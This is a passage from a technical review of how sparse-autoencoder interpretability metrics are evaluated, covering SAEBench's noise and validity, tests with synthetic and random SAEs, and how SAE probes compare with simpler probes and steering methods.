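The main problem is that sparse probing scores stop rising too early. At k = 16, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so sparse probing at that setting can't show which of two good SAEs is better. Part of the correlation may also come from L0. GT-MCC rises slightly or levels off as L0 increases, and a probe that sets its own cut-off can still be accurate when latents are active too often, so denser SAEs could score higher on both measures.

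The audit's standard is lenient because a metric passes if it agrees with either GT-MCC or GT-F1. Sparse probing's correlation with GT-F1 is weaker, between −0.22 and +0.51 on the tasks in the table.

TPP has essentially no correlation with GT-MCC at 10 latents. This correlation improves with more latents, but TPP's correlation with GT-F1 is negative at all three settings. Chanin also ran a control with rare features. An SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for all 16,384 features, so he assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common ones. Its scores on the rarer features should then be unrelated to its quality, but TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was higher for these features (+0.42 to +0.75) than for the common ones. The control is imperfect, because sparse probing also had correlations of about +0.7 on features outside the SAE when Chanin made features more common or their strengths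 more variable. But on the standard version of the benchmark, TPP fails the control and sparse probing passes it.

SCR looks reasonable at 10 latents, but its correlation is −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, or oracle, whose decoder contains the true directions of the first 4,096 features and whose encoder returns their exact values. At 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the oracle.

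The audit doesn't explain the reversal, but it may come from zeroing too many latents. In a perfect SAE, one latent carries the cue and another carries the target. The 500 latents zeroed, out of 4,096, could easily include the target's, which would remove everything the classifier needs. A worse SAE spreads the target over several latents, so zeroing removes less of it. If this is right, the reversal should be weaker in an SAE with 65,000 latents, where 500 is less than 1% of the total. The oracle's result at 10 latents is harder to explain this way.

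The audit also emphasises that SCR's correlation changed from +0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the synthetic model. This is weak evidence because each variant had only five trained SAEs, so both values are within about 1.2 standard errors of the original +0.65. Sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 on the same variants. The results from the 35 SAEs and the oracle are better reasons to distrust SCR.

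SynthSAEBench can't capture everything about a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and they had to guess how many features there are and how strongly they correlate. They call the benchmark a lower bound for SAE designs, because a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This reasoning is weaker for metrics, because the artificial version of a test may differ from the original in a way that matters. The artificial version of SCR, for example, had only 9 to 12 pairs of features per run.

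### Breaking a real SAE

For the second kind of check, the audit uses a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin made two broken copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent is active on the same text as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he made all the weights random and gave all latents the same threshold, chosen to keep L0 about the same.

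| Metric | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

These are averages of three runs with a smaller configuration than SAEBench's default, so they are only comparable with one another.

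Shuffling the decoder does not change sparse probing or autointerp scores because both depend only on the latents' values, which the encoder determines. This insensitivity is fine for someone using latents as detectors but a serious gap for someone editing the model.

The other three metrics edit activations through the decoder, so a shuffle can affect them. SCR drops to zero. The audit counts TPP as passing too, but TPP drops by 0.042 over three runs, and the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs, so the drop could be noise.

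RAVEL's score clearly drops for the broken SAEs, to 0.290, but loss recovered would have exposed the same damage. The test doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so when the reconstruction is meaningless, the model can't answer questions about Paris whichever latents the experimenter copies. The broken SAEs therefore score well below the 0.5 or so for copying no latents. A harder test for RAVEL would be an SAE that reconstructs well but separates concepts badly.

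The random SAE scores lower than the intact one on all six metrics. But if guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, the random SAE still gets about two-thirds of the way from there to the intact SAE's score. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score at k = 5 should therefore be compared with the random SAE's score of about 0.74, which the intact SAE beats by only 0.11.

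The random SAE's autointerp score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get on SAEBench's test by always answering "does not activate". The descriptions of random latents therefore seem not to have helped the judge.

### SAEs for untrained language models

Another approach is to leave the SAE intact and ruin the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with four other versions:

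- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

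They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. A sample of 100 latents could hide small differences, but a high autointerp score clearly doesn't require a trained model.

A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can learn easily described latents for individual tokens, as Bricken and colleagues saw with their shuffled transformer. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract latents. It tended to stay low in the random models because latents responded to one or a few tokens. The autointerp scores did not reflect this difference.

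Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may be correctly describing the simple computation that a random network performs, so this isn't quite a failure of autointerp. But a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

The evidence on other metrics is mixed. On SAEBench's untrained Pythia-1B, sparse probing scores were no better than the residual-stream baseline, as they should be, but TPP scores were higher than on the trained version. Heap and colleagues note that in the board-game study, SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

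### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with random components match fully trained ones on autointerp, sparse probing and RAVEL. This seems to contradict the audit, in which the random SAE was clearly worse. The explanation is mostly in how the two studies built their SAEs. Chanin's random SAE had no training apart from its threshold. Korznikov and colleagues made only one part random and trained the rest on 500 million tokens:

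- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds are trained.

The next table compares all five damaged SAEs, with the score of the matching intact SAE in brackets. The last three rows are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, also at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their random directions come from a uniform distribution.

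| SAE | Encoder | Decoder | Sparse probing (k = 5) | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained, then shuffled | 0.857 (0.858) | 0.290 (0.697) |
| Fully random | Random | Random | 0.744 (0.858) | 0.291 (0.697) |
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Random | 0.768 (0.849) | 0.562 (0.720) |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Partly random | 0.723 (0.849) | 0.728 (0.720) |
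| Frozen encoder | Random | Trained | 0.731 (0.849) | 0.641 (0.720) |

The two studies nearly agree on sparse probing, where a random encoder lowers the score by 0.114 in the audit and by 0.118 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as competitive partly because they focus on k = 1, where the gap is smaller (0.638 against 0.721), and partly because they highlight the best baseline for each metric.

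The autointerp results are also compatible. The soft-frozen decoder, which has a trained encoder, comes closest to the trained SAE, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Since autointerp doesn't use the decoder, this is much like the result for the shuffled decoder. The frozen encoder is the relevant test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

The construction matters most on RAVEL. A fully random SAE can't reconstruct anything, so the language model stops working. In the frozen SAEs, the trained part partly compensates for the random part. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder SAEs explain 43% and 48% of the variance, which is apparently enough for the model to answer some of the questions, though the trained SAE explains 85%. But the frozen decoder SAE scores 0.562, not far above the 0.5 for copying nothing and well below the trained SAE.

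The soft-frozen decoder does match it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of any given feature (about 10⁻³¹⁶ even with 73,728 latents). They conclude that these latents can't align with real features and that RAVEL scores don't depend on learned directions.

This probably underestimates how much a soft-frozen latent can learn. Suppose its starting direction is $r$ and there is a useful feature $f$ perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

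$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has length one and satisfies the constraint, since its similarity with $r$ is exactly 0.8. Its similarity with $f$ is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent is about 30 times closer to the feature than chance would make it.

Korznikov and colleagues' own results for tighter constraints fit this view. RAVEL scores were 0.728 with a minimum similarity of 0.8, 0.712 with 0.9, 0.681 with 0.95, and 0.562 with a frozen decoder. The first three scores lie within 0.047 of one another, about the same as the spread between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05), but the drop to 0.562 is larger. Even a small learned component therefore seems to be useful for editing. RAVEL scores can be used to distinguish learned directions from random ones, but not fully learned directions from partly learned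 ones.

The significance tests show a similar split. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing at k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Of the 19 comparisons without a significant difference, 10 involve the soft-frozen decoder. Another four are RAVEL comparisons at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where even the trained SAE scored only 0.511, so a baseline had almost no room to score lower. With so few runs, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

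Good scores on these metrics don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. That claim is well supported, but the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong for SAEs whose directions are really random. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each metric. The comparison is most informative when the baseline freezes the part that the metric uses, which is the encoder for sparse probing and autointerp and the decoder for tests that edit the model.

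## Noise, and whether scores can tell similar autoencoders apart

Even a metric that measures the right thing is useless for comparing two SAEs if its score varies more between runs than between the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by requiring every SAEBench metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed makes most of the scores repeatable but not precise, because another seed would have given a different score, and there is no way to tell how different from a single run.

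*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* lists five properties of a good metric. One is agreement with the truth where the truth is known, which the synthetic SAEs tested. The other four are:

- The same SAE gets the same score whatever the random seed.
- The score improves as an SAE trains.
- SAEs differ in score by much more than the score's own jitter.
- The ranking doesn't depend on settings that should be interchangeable, such as how many latents to ablate.

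Nearly all the evidence on these four comes from this one audit. Its only author, Chanin, co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the audit is not fully independent. It covers six of SAEBench's metrics. It leaves out unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which Chanin helped to implement for SAEBench. He says he excluded absorption because it diagnoses one particular failure and doesn't measure overall quality. That is reasonable, but Matryoshka SAEs have one of their largest leads on absorption, and the metric's noise remains unmeasured.

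### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, with a different seed each time and without reusing stored activations. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is reseed noise. He reports it as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Smallest trustworthy difference |
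| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes (k = 1) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR (500 latents) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
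| TPP (10 latents) | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP (500 latents) | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The CV exaggerates some of the differences between metrics. Sparse probing at k = 1, SCR at 10 latents and TPP at 10 latents have almost the same standard deviation, and their CVs differ because their means differ. Sparse probing's mean includes the roughly 0.5 that a probe would get by guessing. Subtracting that makes its noise about 4% of the remaining score, close to SCR's. Subtracting autointerp's floor of 0.71 raises its noise to about 3%, but the same correction leaves sae-probes and RAVEL below 1%. TPP at 10 latents is very noisy with or without the correction, because its score is close to zero.

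The average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores is much less noisy than either score. Its standard deviation is 0.001, compared with 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation, so the errors in the two scores must nearly cancel. Each run probably learns a mask that copies somewhat more or fewer latents, which raises one score and lowers the other. It is therefore safe to compare SAEs by the average, but not by either score alone.

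Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs: a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. The order of the metrics was similar, but the amount of noise differed enough that a figure from one SAE is only a rough guide to another. He estimates that standard deviations vary by up to a factor of about two between the four SAEs, but his tables show much larger gaps. For SCR at 500 latents, the standard deviation is 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2 small.

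### The smallest trustworthy difference

The last column of the table shows how far apart two SAEs have to be, with one run each, before the gap is significant at the 5% level. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ². With σ known exactly, the threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But Chanin has only an estimate, $s$, from five runs, so he uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

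$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sae-probes at k = 5, this is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs is no reason to prefer one. For SCR at 500 latents it is 0.086, about a quarter of the score, and for TPP at 10 latents it is larger than the score.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

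where $t_{2S-2}$ is the corresponding value for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.776 × 0.816 = 2.3 standard deviations for three runs and 2.306 × 0.632 = 1.5 for five. The audit gives 1.6 and 1.0, which are the results without the factor of √2 and are therefore too lenient. For SCR at 500 latents, the correct thresholds are about 0.050 and 0.032.

On SCR at 500 latents, the wider of the two Gemma Scope SAEs averaged 0.351 and the narrower one 0.302. Between single runs, that gap of 0.049 would be indistinguishable from noise. With five runs of each, the threshold is about 0.044 after accounting for noise in both SAEs, so the wider one's lead is just large enough to count. At 10 latents, however, the narrower SAE leads by 0.287 to 0.174, a gap far larger than any of these thresholds. The two settings therefore rank the SAEs in opposite orders, and chance is unlikely to explain either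 result.

Feature splitting could explain the reversal, as it could explain why SCR declines with width. In this pair the wide SAE catches up at 100 latents, partly because the narrow SAE's score drops from 0.410 at 50 latents to 0.302 at 500. With most of the SAEBench designs, the wide SAE did not catch up.

The thresholds may be too strict when researchers score both SAEs with the same seed, because the two runs then share some random choices and part of the noise may cancel in the difference between their scores.

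They are too lenient for comparing designs, because they ignore variation between training runs. Rescoring the same SAE changed its RAVEL score by about 0.001, but the standard deviation between training runs was 0.009 in the natural gradient flow paper and larger still in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. This variation is not surprising, since Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same data for *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and found about 35% of latents in only one of them. With a standard deviation of 0.009, a researcher would need about 13 training runs per design for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01.

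### Scores during training

To see how scores change during training, Chanin trained 16 SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran the metrics on snapshots of each. They form two sets:

- The cross-architecture set has four very different SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka with k = 50 and k = 100. Each trained once, on 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 snapshots.
- The Matryoshka set has four close variants, each trained with three seeds on 300 million tokens. Instead of using fixed cut-offs, these SAEs draw new ones at random at every training step, and the variants differ only in how many they draw (one to four).

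For all four SAEs in the cross-architecture set, reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement improved steadily, while SCR and TPP at 500 latents fell. TPP fell by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens, or up to about 0.09 over the run, which is well above its reseed noise.

With fewer latents, the results are mixed. TPP at 10 latents rose on all four SAEs, and the decline began somewhere between 20 and 50 latents. SCR at 10 latents fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not on the Matryoshka SAEs.

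The decline at 500 latents shows only that a briefly trained SAE can outscore a fully trained one, because Chanin's slopes start after the first 100 million tokens. Chanin argues that the decline implies something clearly wrong, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But in 2024 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues saw both scores rise early in training, and Chanin's random SAE scored about zero on both at 10 latents.

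### Whether a falling score means a bad metric

The argument against a metric that falls during training depends on SAEs getting better as they train. Their training loss improves, but it also rewards absorption, which increases with training time. *C2R* (2026) proves, for a pair of latents, that the loss also rewards splitting, under TopK as well as the L1 penalty. A metric that measures how well concepts are separated could therefore fall because the SAE has become worse at separating them.

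Karvonen and colleagues interpreted the decline of SCR with width in much the same way, and the results at 10 latents fit this explanation. SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs but held up on the Matryoshka SAEs, which, unlike the BatchTopK SAEs, have protection against absorption. This is the pattern expected from a working metric, though four SAEs are only weak evidence.

At 500 latents, the more likely cause is that zeroing so many also removes the intended concept, which hurts better SAEs more, as it may have done on SynthSAEBench. Splitting doesn't explain these results, because if training splits gender from 5 latents into 20, zeroing 500 should still remove all of them. The Matryoshka SAEs also declined at this setting. Removing the intended concept would be a real flaw, but at a setting that Karvonen and colleagues already considered too large for human analysis.

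A metric can also fall during training and still rank SAEs correctly, if they have all trained for the same length of time. TPP at 500 latents fell in both sets, but it ranked the four Matryoshka variants in nearly the same order for every training seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. On synthetic SAEs, its correlation with the recovery of true features was +0.60, although it failed the control with rare features.

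So a decline during training is a reason to investigate a metric but not enough to reject it. The audit reports the recovery of true features only for finished SAEs, but researchers could settle the question by saving snapshots during training on SynthSAEBench and checking whether SCR falls while recovery rises.

### Very different SAEs and close variants

For the cross-architecture set, Chanin computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical jitter between snapshots, after removing the overall trend. At a ratio of 1, choosing a winner from one snapshot is close to a coin flip. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for default sparse probing at k = 1, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for autointerp.

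Chanin notes that no other kind of metric comes close to reconstruction in precision. An SAE with 100 active latents will almost always reconstruct better than one with 50, regardless of which SAE is better. A precise score also doesn't guarantee that the latents have settled. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with little compute whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, although their decoder directions matched across seeds hardly better than random directions would.

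Researchers more often compare close variants, and the Matryoshka set tests this. Chanin divided the variance of each metric into three parts. If $x_{v,s,t}$ is the score of variant $v$ with training seed $s$ at snapshot $t$, they are

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\,x\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{mean}_t\,x)\big)$$

$$V_{\text{snapshot}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\,x\big)$$

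The first is the signal, and a metric's variant share is the signal's fraction of the total. Chanin counts a variant share above 0.20 as reliable, because shares that high occurred less than once in 1,000 trials when he simulated pure noise. The table shows nine of the 34 scores he analysed. The last column is the average rank correlation between the rankings from different training seeds.

| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Snapshot share | Agreement between seeds |
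| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of live latents | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes (k = 1) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
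| TPP (500 latents) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Only seven of the 34 pass. Chanin calls four of them core reconstruction metrics. One of these four, the fraction of live latents, doesn't measure reconstruction, and the other three (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure nearly the same thing. The remaining three that pass are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

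RAVEL's place on the list is doubtful. The simulation treats the noise in each snapshot as independent, but snapshots from one training run share the variation caused by that run's seed. Even if all four variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would differ, with a variance of about a third of the variance between seeds. For RAVEL, the variance between variants is 2.9 times this amount, below the ratio of about 4.1 that a standard F-test requires. For sae-probes the ratio is 8 to 10, so its signal looks real. TPP at 500 latents would also pass the F-test. It fails Chanin's test because that test counts its steady decline as snapshot noise, a bias he acknowledges for metrics that change steadily during training.

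For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at 10 latents and sparse probing at k = 1, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. This is weak evidence against those scores, because if the best variant were picked at random each time, the same would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34. Chanin treats the result only as an illustration.

A more basic problem with the Matryoshka set is that nobody knows whether its four variants differ in quality. Reconstruction separates them perfectly, but that shows only that they differ in reconstruction. If drawing two cut-offs per step is as good as drawing three, a perfect metric would give both variants the same score and so fail this test. The results show that most of the metrics can't help a researcher choose between these variants, but the variants may be equally good.

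The same applies to the agreement between metrics, which drops from 0.44 on the cross-architecture set to 0.08 on the Matryoshka set. If the variants are nearly equal, each metric ranks them mostly by noise, and the rankings won't match. Chanin also points to sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10, which correlated at −0.4 with each other on the Matryoshka set. Two random rankings of four SAEs have a correlation that low or lower 38% of the time.

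### Whether to drop SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers avoid SCR and TPP and report reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement. The case is strong against TPP at 10 latents, where its scores are mostly noise and unrelated to how well an SAE recovers true features, and against SCR from 50 latents upwards, where better synthetic SAEs score lower.

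The case against using SCR at 10 or 20 latents is weaker. Its signal-to-noise ratio there was 3.5 to 3.9 on the cross-architecture set, higher than for RAVEL or autointerp, which Chanin recommends. Its reseed noise is also small compared with the differences that SAEBench reported. If a typical design scores 0.3, a lead of 30% is 0.09, or about three times the smallest trustworthy difference. SCR can therefore still help separate very different designs, although the perfect synthetic SAE that scored below 11 trained ones is a good reason not to rely on it alone. It cannot separate close variants, but neither can default sparse probing at k = 1, which is on the recommended list.

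Chanin acknowledges that the audit used only three training seeds, the minimum for dividing up the variance, and that the cross-architecture set has only one seed per SAE. He also notes that the Matryoshka SAEs may not have finished improving after 300 million tokens, and that all the results on training come from a single language model, Gemma-2-2B. He warns that a metric could pass every check and still give wrong results for real language models.

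He proposes three repairs: using more datasets with greater variety, making the probes inside the metrics more reliable, and choosing latents reproducibly instead of sampling them at random. The success of sae-probes supports the first two but doesn't show which matters more. Going from 35 tasks to 113 should reduce noise by a factor of about 1.8 if the tasks are independent and equally noisy. At k = 1, noise fell by a factor of four or more on three of the four SAEs, so the cross-validated penalty probably helps too. Better probes might also improve SCR, which is sensitive to how its probe is trained. When Chanin raised the probe's training batch size from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with the recovery of true features fell from +0.79 to +0.54, on a set that included the broken SAEs and the perfect one.

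The third repair would matter mainly for autointerp, and it looks harder. Scoring the same 1,000 latents every time halved the noise on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE but made little difference on the other three SAEs, where most of the noise must come from the language models that write and judge the descriptions. To reuse a fixed list of latents on another SAE, someone would also have to match latents between the two, and many have no counterpart.

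*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* is listed on the ICML 2026 website. No published reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Chanin has released the code and the trained SAEs, so other researchers could check the variance analysis without training anything.

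## Comparison with simpler methods

A precise metric helps a researcher choose between two SAEs, but the decision to use an SAE at all also depends on how well other methods perform. Suppose one SAE scores 0.75 on a task, another scores 0.70, and a simple classifier scores 0.95. The first SAE is better than the second, but there is no reason to use either for that task.

SAEBench is designed for choosing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, but they keep those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria. Including them does not harm the rankings of SAEs, but a simpler method may still suit such a task better than the highest-ranked SAE.

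### Editing one fact or variable

On RAVEL, SAEBench's supervised reference method scores 0.87, compared with 0.706 for the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE. The baseline is about 0.5, so the SAE achieves a little over half of the supervised method's gain. The mask that selects the SAE's latents is also trained on labelled examples, so supervision alone doesn't explain the gap. But the mask can only select from latents that the SAE learned without information about which facts would matter.

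*MIB* makes a similar comparison for causal variables, which are intermediate quantities a model may compute on the way to its answer, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. As in RAVEL, the experimenter swaps in the features that supposedly carry the variable, taken in this example from the same question with its options in another order, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The benchmark's other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, school science questions and the sentence-completion task with two names that Makelov and colleagues used.

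The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions in the activation carry the variable. SAE latents were no better than neurons, the paper's term for the entries of the original activation vector. The tie with neurons is a worse result for SAEs than the loss to distributed alignment search, because nobody trained those entries to be interpretable. The tie also agrees with what Chaudhary and Geiger found for facts about cities in GPT-2 small. Supervised methods have since improved substantially by using non-linear functions in training, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB.

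### Probes with and without an SAE

SAEs are easier to compare with simpler methods on detecting a labelled concept, because ordinary probes take little compute and are well understood. An SAE can't add information, since its latents are computed from the same activation that an ordinary probe takes as input in full. It could still help if training data is poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise than one that can use thousands of arbitrary numbers.

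*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which later became the basis of the sae-probes metric. The tasks include telling whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments use the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The five kinds of ordinary probe range from logistic regression to small neural networks. The SAE probes are k-sparse probes with k = 16 or 128.

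If researchers try many SAEs and report the best test score, they will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues instead simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task, and then measured how that method did on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly as a result. The harder conditions gave these results:

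| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
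| Shifted data | Language, names or style changed in 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |

The result on shifted data is the most surprising, because a latent that tracks a concept should keep working when the wording changes. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". It was scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have seemed correct to anyone who checked it only in English.

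An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to maximums, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved how the ordinary probes combined tokens, by having them learn which ones to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. With so few wins, the size of the drop is uncertain, but SAE probes lost on most datasets in every version.

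Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so choosing a better SAE would probably not have changed the outcome much.

The study is strong evidence against using SAEs for ordinary classification, but weaker evidence that their latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

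### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a single safety task. A probe on Gemma 2 9B had to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, including when the request came with a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's refusals). The training set had 4,046 examples, and the main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test examples were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat that text in capital letters.

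The team expected sparse probes to do well here, because a probe on a few latents for danger or violence should ignore accidental features of the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new examples. Probes on single latents couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

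Part of the loss came from the reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the Gemma Scope SAE's output scored only 0.002 lower on familiar examples than a probe trained on the original activation, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered little in training but much more on unfamiliar prompts.

The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, and a good SAE would represent misleading cues as clearly as useful ones. SAEs were still the worse choice for this monitor, but it is unclear from this result whether the cause was poor latents or the attempt to detect intent from a handful of concepts.

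The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their probing results would not have been enough on their own to justify this, but that parallel studies had found negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. They don't consider SAEs useless, and recommend that future work look for fundamental limitations instead of better reconstruction-sparsity curves. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider change in the team's approach, from complete reverse-engineering to methods that it can test on safety-related tasks. Google DeepMind still continued its work on SAEs, and released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

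### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

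For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

The score is 0 if any of its three parts is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer without the concept scores 0. The table shows averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC.

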